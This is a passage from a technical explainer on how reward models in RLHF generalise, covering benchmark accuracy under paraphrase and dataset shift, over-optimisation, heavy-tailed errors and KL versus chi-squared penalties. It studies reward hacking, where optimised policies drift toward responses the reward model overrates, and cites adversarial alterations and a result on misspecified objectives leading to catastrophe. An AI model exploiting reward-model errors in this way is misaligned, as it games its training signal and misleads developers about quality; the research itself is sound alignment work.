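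Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the ones that agreed as preferred. Reward models built on four small language models learned these labels perfectly and also ranked every pair of paraphrased responses correctly.

They then trained a second kind of reward model, called an implicit reward model, from the same language models with the same labels and loss. It scores a response by how much training has raised the response's probability under the language model, so it has no separate scoring layer. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, relies on this kind of score. The implicit models also fitted the original responses perfectly, but ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Training had raised the probability of particular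 words, which can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues rule out the alternative explanation that implicit models do worse because they must also learn to write good responses. In a puzzle about finding routes through a graph, implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not generate any.

The contrast was less extreme in larger experiments. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons between chat responses, and measured how often each picked the better response.

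| Test responses | Standard reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Standard reward models were better than implicit models on chat, but paraphrasing and translation still lowered their accuracy by almost nine percentage points, so their hidden states captured more than meaning. They were worse than implicit models on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. When both types were trained on maths instead, standard models scored 98.8% on a second set of maths comparisons with different surface forms, while implicit models scored 51.5%.

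Other recent work suggests that much of the useful information is present before any preference training. *DiT-Reward* (2026) built reward models for image generators by adding a small scoring network to a frozen generator. These reached between 57.5% and 78.0% on four tests of preference prediction, and training the whole network added another 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared small language models pretrained from different random seeds. How easily a linear model could read a task's answer from the frozen hidden states predicted how well each model generalised after fine-tuning. These were not reward models, but similar differences from pretraining could lead two reward models that agree on test data to disagree elsewhere.

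Preference training can also damage useful features. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training a strong reward model on labels from a weaker one, then froze the features and used high-quality labels to fit the same type of linear scorer to each model's features. ANCHOR, which tries to preserve the pretrained features, did best, beating ordinary training by 4.1 percentage points on the source dataset and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two unseen datasets. The test measures only how much information about preferences survives overall, so it can't distinguish a feature for helpfulness from one for verbosity.

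### When a correlated feature replaces quality

Pretraining supplies features for length, formatting and tone as well as for meaning. If one of these correlates with quality in the labels, training can make it contribute much of the score. How much each feature contributes depends on how prominent it is in the hidden state. If length produces a difference three times as large as quality does in the two-feature example, every training difference is (1, 3), and gradient descent from zero learns weights of (0.2, 0.6). The score gap on training pairs is still 2, but length now contributes 1.8 of it and quality only 0.2. If quality produced the larger difference by the same ratio, the shares would be reversed.

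This helps explain why the same method can generalise well in one case and badly in another. Real datasets also contain many comparisons where the better response is shorter or plainer, which limits how much the reward model can rely on a correlated feature such as length.

Such correlations are easy to find in preference data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for them automatically in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest features were unrelated to particular words, and most of the signal came from the length and formatting of the rejected responses. In another part, length changed the odds of the label by a factor of two. A third part, on following precise instructions, had no significant features among 95 candidates. These results mean that a model could do better than chance on parts of the benchmark using length and formatting alone,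 but because RewardBench 2 is a test set, they don't show what any reward model learned.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, report that reward models often exploit correlations with length and with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They treat each text as the product of hidden variables, some of which reflect real preferences while others only correlate with them. They prove that the variables reflecting real preferences can be recovered from data, and their method reduced the bias in experiments on synthetic and real datasets. This guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data arose. If quality and length always rise together, as in the two-feature example, the labels fit a preference for length just as well as a preference for quality.

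The choice of comparisons can change what a reward model learns even when its features stay the same. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear scorers on frozen features from a model that processes images and text, using deliberately altered captions as the worse responses. The signals a scorer learned depended on the training comparisons and on the layer that supplied the features. Scorers with similar benchmark results could have learned different signals, and the one with higher benchmark accuracy was not always better at choosing the best of n captions.

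## How accurate are reward models on responses unlike those they were trained on?

Shared features can make a reward model accurate or inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, so researchers have to test it. They usually measure its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred response the higher score in comparisons it never trained on. Guessing would give 50%. They then repeat the test on comparisons that differ from the training data in a known way.

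The drop in a reward model's accuracy on responses unlike its training data is more informative than the accuracy itself, because even a perfect reward model would not match every choice made by raters who disagree with each other.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues separated the effects of new prompts from those of new responses. They tested a public reward model trained on English summaries of Reddit posts on comparisons of the same kind. They then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

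| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Here, confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of predictions.

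Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. Some of the drop may come from translation errors, which could make the better summary worse than the other.

LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. As they altered more of each response, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident on mildly altered responses. On heavily altered ones, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text, although it is unclear whether the original labels still apply to text that garbled. Results on the translated responses were similar to those from altering about 15% of the words. A policy in training usually writes fluent text, which is probably closer to the mild case, where calibration was worst.

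Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This suggests that the reward model scored summaries partly on qualities that don't depend on the post.

Researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the reward scores r(a) and r(b) alone, using −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), which is high when both scores are low. This measure separated translated responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 73%, meaning that a randomly chosen translated case would rank above a randomly chosen ordinary one 73% of the time. The AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, and chance is 50%. The signal may be weak partly because training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of the scores.

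### From one preference dataset to another

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested a broader shift. Using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, they trained each reward model on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF (human choices between an assistant's answers), Arena (human votes between pairs of chatbots) or UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels). They tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on five other datasets, which could differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the labelling.

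They trained both standard (explicit) reward models and the implicit kind that direct preference optimisation (DPO) produces. Averaging their nine combinations of language model and training set gives these results:

| Reward model | Own dataset | Other datasets | Average fall | Range of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% | 10.4 points | 3.4 to 14.2 |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% | 13.2 points | 7.5 to 18.5 |

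Explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on familiar data, where the explicit model won 52% of the matchups, but on unfamiliar data the explicit model won over 90%. Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum drop of 7% for DPO. These figures appear to describe how far the implicit models fell short of the explicit ones on unfamiliar data, since the average shortfall in the table is 2.8 points. Accuracy fell several times further than that for both kinds of model between familiar and unfamiliar data.

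Lin and colleagues also tested changes in prompts and responses separately. Models trained on Reddit summaries scored summaries of news articles, and models trained on UltraFeedback scored new responses that Llama 3 models wrote to the same prompts. The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones in both cases. The difference also affected training. When each kind of reward model labelled new responses for two further rounds of DPO, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

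Falls like these can be misleading, because some datasets are harder or have noisier labels than others. It is fairer to compare different reward models on the same test set. Lin and colleagues' detailed results for explicit models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma allow this:

| Training data | HH-RLHF test | UltraFeedback test | Arena test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% | 63.9% | 67.4% |
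| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| Arena | 54.2% | 66.2% | 74.1% |

On the HH-RLHF test, the model trained on Arena was 16 points less accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF, and only slightly better than guessing. Some of this gap may reflect different standards, because HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A reward model that learned to favour helpful answers would get some of the harmlessness comparisons wrong even if it judged helpfulness perfectly. On the Arena test, however, the model trained on UltraFeedback did as well as the one trained on Arena. UltraFeedback is a much larger dataset, which may have made up for the difference between the training and test data.

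*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested transfer between datasets with more similar standards, staying within a group of three helpfulness datasets or a group of three harmlessness datasets. Its results imply that 8-billion-parameter models trained on one dataset's original labels were on average about 5 points less accurate on a second dataset than models trained on that second dataset. The average gap in the Gemma table is about 10 points. The larger models may partly explain the smaller gap, and the datasets still differed in prompts, response styles and labelling rules all at once.

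Reward models' performance on familiar data poorly predicted their performance on other data. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by a 1-billion-parameter model. It beat the smaller model by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

### Rewording without changing the answer

A reward model can also fail on familiar content in a new form. Reward models are most commonly tested on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response. By 2025 several models had scored 95% or more on it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these comparisons in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were adversarial,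 such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of faulty code.

They tested ten leading reward models and found large falls in accuracy across sizes and types, in many cases to below 50%. They also trained a model of their own on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations:

| Part of the benchmark | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alterations | Fall from paraphrasing alone |
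|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

The paraphrasing column is a better guide to ordinary use because the adversarial alterations lower the overall average. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning.

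In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong solution puts it under a heading, so a reward model can score well by judging format instead of correctness. Format plays the same role here as length in the two-feature example. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case. The standard reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations.

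Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss:

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is a paraphrase of response y and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty roughly halved the average fall on ordinary chat, from 15.3 to 7.9 points, at a cost of 3.1 points of original accuracy. It also helped against alterations that were nothing like paraphrases. When they used the two reward models to choose or train on responses, a language model acting as judge preferred the results of the penalised model in up to 59% of cases.

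### Where reward models hold up

Reward models can stay accurate under large shifts from their training data. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA-based reward models on 69 shifts, some extreme and others aimed at particular failures. The models generalised "remarkably well" across the extreme shifts, partly because they tended to give high scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to a language model. This works as long as the better response is also the more natural one. The models often failed when a prompt offered $100 or a free personal trainer in return for a wrong answer.

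These results fit the shared-features account, which also explains why the distance between two datasets poorly predicts how much accuracy falls.

Accuracy also depends on the skill a comparison tests. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. The best model, which had 8 billion parameters, scored 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers, but 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Most of the other leading models scored below 55% on precise instructions.

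Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower on average than on the original, but the drop doesn't directly measure the effect of unfamiliar prompts. On most of the new benchmark, the model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one would pick it out of four only 73% of the time. Public reward models are also trained on different data, so their scores reflect differences in data and ability as well as the effect of unfamiliar text.

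Other benchmarks test for specific weaknesses. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and resist style biases. It also describes RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

### From benchmark scores to better policies

A benchmark is useful to developers if reward models with higher scores lead to better policies. For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses selected with them. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from one language model, used each of 113 reward models to select one, and measured the quality of the selected responses on seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction-following.

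The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The researchers recorded the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results would not reflect any decline that a reward model caused late in training.

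Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. The starting model had the larger effect. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results, and recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

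*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, those with higher scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. This may be because developers had started to tune their reward models to the benchmark.

### What pairwise accuracy hides

Pairwise accuracy measures which response has the higher score but not by how much. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed scores drastically while leaving the rankings mostly unchanged, so the fall in accuracy understates how unstable the scores were.

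The size of an error matters in reinforcement learning because many algorithms compare each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. They make responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 9, 2, 1 and 0. The model ranks all six pairs correctly, but its scores average 3, so training makes the second response less probable. The true rewards average 1.5, so training should make that response more probable.

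Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the reward model most needs to be right about whether a response is above or below average. They also point out that its reliability on this varies between responses, which an average over a test set can't show.

RewardBench 2 measures the size of score gaps in one of its six areas. That area uses prompts that have several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of a reward model's mark in this area depends on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

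Pairwise accuracy is also an average over typical pairs, so it can be high even when the reward model makes a rare error with large consequences. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses has a flaw that earns it the highest possible score, though people would rank it last, and the reward model correctly ranks every pair without a flawed response. A random pair includes a flawed response about 0.2% of the time, so the model's pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%. Best-of-16 would return a flawed response for 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,000 would return one for 63%.

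A second reward model might have an accuracy of only 90% but make mistakes only when comparing responses of nearly equal quality. It would do far better than the first model at best-of-1,000. A benchmark with two or four responses per prompt would usually rank the first model higher, because it would rarely include a flawed response.

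## Why does optimising the policy lead it to wrongly scored responses?

Unlike a benchmark, optimisation selects responses for their high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and optimising the policy favours both kinds. Optimisation can therefore make an error common even if it was rare among the labelled responses.

### Overrated responses spread and underrated ones disappear

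Suppose two responses are equally good and the reference policy writes them equally often, but the reward model scores one a point too high and the other a point too low. The average error is zero. With β at 0.5, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective makes the overrated response e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other. The overrated response then accounts for 98% of the times the policy writes either one, and the average error rises from 0 to 0.96, even though the reward model's scores have not changed.

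Reinforcement learning gradually shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. When the policy happens to write an overrated response, training makes that response more probable, so the policy writes it more often and training reinforces it again. An underrated response becomes less probable until the policy hardly ever writes it. Overrating does more damage than underrating. If the reward model underrates a good response, the policy can usually find another that is nearly as good, but if the reward model overrates a bad one, that response can come to dominate the policy's output. People who later read the new policy's responses will also see far more overrated ones than underrated ones.

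Selecting for error doesn't always make the policy worse. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Error then accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, so on average it makes up 20% of a response's score. A response with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 3.2. As selection gets stronger, quality rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising. For quality to fall, the errors have to be larger on some responses than on others.

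### One unfamiliar response in a thousand

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 of the reference policy's responses are familiar, with the quality and errors just described, and the remaining one is unfamiliar. Unfamiliar responses all have a true quality of −1, and the errors in their scores average zero with a standard deviation of 4. The reward model's scores for them are therefore correct on average, but individual scores are often far from the true quality.

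In best-of-10, only about 1% of samples contain an unfamiliar response, and that response gets the highest score about a quarter of the time. A best-of-10,000 sample contains about ten unfamiliar responses. Their scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 4, and the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best unfamiliar score averages −1 + 4 × 1.54, or about 5.2. The largest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85, and familiar scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the best familiar score averages 1.12 × 3.85, or about 4.3.

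| n | Chance that the pick is unfamiliar | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 9.0 | −1.0 |

The score increases with each row of the table, while true quality peaks and then falls below the reference policy's average. The wide spread of scores for unfamiliar responses is enough to cause this over-optimisation when the sample is large, even if the reward model has no systematic bias towards them.

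Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a more extreme case, in which a highly capable AI pursues a fixed, misspecified objective in a complex environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Constraining the AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as an intermediate n does in the table.

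### How far accuracy carries over to a new policy

A general bound connects a reward model's error on the labelled distribution with its error on a new policy's responses. Let e be the error in a response's score, and let w be the density ratio π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), which is how many times more likely the new policy is to write the response than the reference policy. An average over the new policy's responses is the same as an average over the reference policy's responses with weights w. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

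E_π|e| = E_π₀(w · |e|) ≤ √E_π₀(w²) · √E_π₀(e²)

The last factor is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The other factor depends only on how far the policy has moved. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, which equals E_π₀(w²) − 1. So

average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) · root-mean-square error under the reference policy

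The quantity 1 + χ² also equals the average of w under the new policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this average to measure coverage, where a low value means that the labelled data represent the policy well. (The paper defines χ² with an extra factor of one half, so it writes the quantity as 1 + 2χ².) For best-of-n, w is n·u^(n−1), so the coverage is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2.

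In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.52, only slightly more than the 0.5 for familiar responses alone. A policy that wrote only unfamiliar responses, in their original proportions, would have a density ratio of 1,000 on all of them. The bound on its average error is √1,000 × 0.52, or about 16, but the actual average size of the error is about 3.2. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which all the measured error falls on the unfamiliar responses.

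The derivation assumes that the labelled responses come from the reference policy. If they don't, w has to compare the new policy with the distribution they came from. This matters for developers who use an existing reward model, because a policy can stay very close to its own reference policy and still be far from the responses that people labelled. This may partly explain why some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs when the reward models had been trained on different prompts from those used in the run.

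Comparisons determine only score gaps, so Huang and colleagues' version of the bound covers the error in the score gap between a response from the new policy and one from the reference policy. It limits how much the reward model can misjudge the new policy's improvement over the reference policy.

A more serious weakness is that the density ratio compares exact texts. A policy that only switched from American to British spelling could have an enormous χ², although the reward model would probably score its responses almost as accurately as before. The divergence also compounds with length. If the tokens are independent and 1 + χ² is 1.1 for each, then for a 200-token response it is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The covariance bound for linear reward models avoids this problem because it measures distance in features, but it requires fixed features. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that coverage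 measures of this kind can be tighter, and that their own techniques don't appear to extend to them.

### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. They differ most when a policy moves a modest amount of probability onto a very rare response.

Suppose the policy moves 10% of its probability onto a region where the reference policy has a probability of one in a million. The density ratio there is 100,000. The KL divergence is

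0.1 · log(100,000) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats

With β at 0.1, the KL penalty for that is 0.106 points of score. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.1² / 10⁻⁶, or 10,000, so the bound allows the average error to be 100 times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy.

Best-of-7 has almost the same KL divergence, 1.09 nats, but its 1 + χ² is only 3.8, so it can amplify the error at most about twofold. A KL budget of roughly one nat therefore allows both a policy whose scores remain about as reliable as before and one whose scores may be worthless.

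Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) ask when a reward model's low training error guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an expected error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L, where regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

Their first result is that any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe, provided that ε is smaller than L times the lowest of those probabilities. There are 10⁹⁰ possible responses of twenty tokens, so the lowest probability is at most 10⁻⁹⁰, and no developer could train or test a reward model to such precision.

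For any fixed ε, many realistic distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues prove this for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce. The proof uses a reward model that is right almost everywhere but gives that one response a very high score. If a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million, at most two in a million random comparisons would include it, so the error in its score barely affects training, however large it is. But if the response scores two points above everything else and β is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies its odds by e²⁰, and the optimised policy would produce it 99.8% of the time.

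Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in very many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost no examples of some of these styles. More data of the same kind may not help. If 100 bad policies share no responses, any data distribution must give at least one policy's responses a total probability of 1% or less. They show that, with ε at 0.01, no data distribution is safe if there are enough such policies.

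These worst-case results establish that a bad reward model could fit the labels, not that training is likely to produce one, and Fluri and colleagues describe them as weak evidence about current methods. To fail this way, a real reward model would have to score the emoji version very differently from the same answer with spaces. The tests of paraphrases and altered formats suggest that real models sometimes make such errors, but that their shared features prevent many of them.

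### When errors have heavy tails

How much a policy can gain from rare errors depends on how large those errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that the key distinction is whether the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% gains at least 10 points of average score for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Larger errors allow a similar gain with less divergence. Raising the probability of errors above one million to one in 100,000 also gains about 10 points, but for only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors there are policies with an arbitrarily high score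 and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality has light tails, such a policy is no better than the reference policy, since it produces nearly the same responses nearly all the time.

For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, by contrast, raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

The problem remains if selection by score replaces the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues analyse an optimiser that accepts any response whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is then almost always due to an extreme error, so it carries hardly any information about quality.

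They also show that true quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens if error and quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. In the example with one unfamiliar response in a thousand, every distribution has light tails. If all the responses were familiar, the policy's true quality would be 1/β, which is consistent with this result.

The unfamiliar responses break the independence assumption because they have larger errors and lower quality. The exact solution weights each kind of response by the average of e^(score/β), which for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is e^(m/β + s²/(2β²)). As β falls, the s² term grows faster than the m term, so the kind with the most variable scores eventually gets the most weight.

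| β | Share of unfamiliar responses | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.49 |
| 1.25 | 4.8% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | −1.0 |

Light tails are therefore not enough for a KL penalty to protect quality. Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in responses of middling quality. They expect that errors will not be independent of quality in practice, and suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails.

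That evidence comes from two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores of the chat responses were close to normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger reward model overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the chat model would grow by about 13 nats. This makes an extremely heavy tail in that reward model less likely, but the search could cover only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible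 sequences. It also measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward. But the cap would also hide real differences in quality among responses that would otherwise score above it, and it wouldn't fix the example, where scores of 5 or 6 are enough to cause the problem.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

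If χ² measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over, it is natural to use it as the penalty. Huang and colleagues show why this works. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in score gaps under the reference policy. The reward model can overstate a policy's improvement by at most ε√(1 + χ²), which is no more than ε + ε√χ². After subtracting a penalty of β·χ², the overstatement is at most

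ε + ε√χ² − β·χ² ≤ ε + ε²/(4β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy, so with ε at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the penalised score can't overstate the improvement by more than about 1.1 points for any policy. The KL penalty gives no such bound, because the potential error grows with the square root of the density ratio, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called χPO, a one-line change to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO treats β · log w as a response's score, and χPO uses β · (w + log w). For high scores, the density ratio w then grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can have density ratios up to about e²⁰, or 485 million. Under χPO's combined penalty, they stay around 21 or less.

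One example has four possible responses and n labelled comparisons. The reference policy writes a safe response (true reward ½) half of the time, a good response (reward 1) and a bad response (reward 0) with probability 1/(2n) each, and a fourth response (reward 0) the rest of the time. With a probability of about 13%, neither the good response nor the bad one appears in any comparison. The labels are then equally consistent with either of the two having the reward of 1, so the reward model may assign it to the bad one.

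Let n be 1,000 and β be 0.05, and suppose the reward model scores the bad response too high. The KL-penalised policy then writes the bad response 96% of the time. The probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 4%, although its score is exactly right. With χPO's penalty and the same scores, the policy writes the safe response more than 99% of the time and the bad one about 0.5% of the time.

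In the example, no algorithm could reliably find the good response, because the labels contain no information about it. But the labels did support choosing the safe response, and the KL-penalised policy still moved away from it. Huang and colleagues argue from this that over-optimisation is partly the algorithm's fault and not an inevitable result of missing labels. They prove that χPO falls short of any policy that the labelled data cover well by at most order √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage. Comparable guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy it might choose.

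A larger β would also have made the KL penalty work here. With β at 0.15, the policy writes the safe response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to make the penalty fail at every value of β. Their claim is about how quickly the shortfall shrinks as the number of labels grows, and it shrinks far faster with χPO.

Their guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model, labelled pairs from the reference policy, and a language model flexible enough to represent the ideal policy. The error bound has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers can't observe. They also prove that if preferences can be cyclic, no algorithm can offer a guarantee based only on how well the data cover the best policy.

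They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge each summary against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO (the top row), the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. χPO's advantage is that it still works at bad settings where DPO fails. Part of this advantage may come from χPO penalising the policy more strongly at the same β, since it also kept the policy closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The experiment doesn't compare the two at equal KL. Huang and colleagues also have guarantees for a χ² penalty with a separately trained reward model, but they didn't test that version, which is the closest to standard RLHF.

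### Why KL penalties often work anyway

Developers have trained useful assistants with KL penalties for years, so the worst cases can't be typical. The theory suggests that the penalty is enough under several conditions.

One is that the errors are modest everywhere. Aouad and colleagues use an entropy inequality to limit how much true reward a policy can gain within a KL budget, and the same inequality also limits the error. For any positive number t,

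t · E_π(e) ≤ KL + log E_π₀(e^(t·e))

If the errors under the reference policy average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the best value of t gives

average error under the new policy ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

The policy that moved 10% of its probability onto a one-in-a-million region has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats. With σ at 0.5, its average error is at most 0.73 points. The chi-squared bound allowed 50 points for the same root-mean-square error because it makes no assumption about the shape of the tails. If the errors are normal, even the worst one-in-a-million region has an average error of only about 2.5 points, so a KL penalty is adequate.

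σ is hard to know in advance. In the example with unfamiliar responses, the root-mean-square error is 0.52, but the formula holds at every KL budget only if σ is 4. A developer who estimated σ from an ordinary held-out sample would get a value almost eight times too small. The condition therefore depends on the reward model's accuracy on rare kinds of response, which ordinary tests seldom measure.

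Reinforcement learning also may not find the best policy for a given objective, which is the policy the theorems describe, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples. If a run samples 250,000 responses from the reference policy, it has about a 22% chance of including at least one from a region with a probability of one in a million. Kwa and colleagues likewise point out that their worst policies exist but that training may not find them. They think score and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to improve.

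This protects best-of-n and short training runs better than long ones. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio between the new and previous policies' probabilities, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. Training can therefore reach a bizarre text through a series of small changes if each one raises the score. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates longer answers, the policy can drift towards lengths that the reference policy would almost never have written. No such series of changes leads to an isolated error, such as a high score for one strange string.

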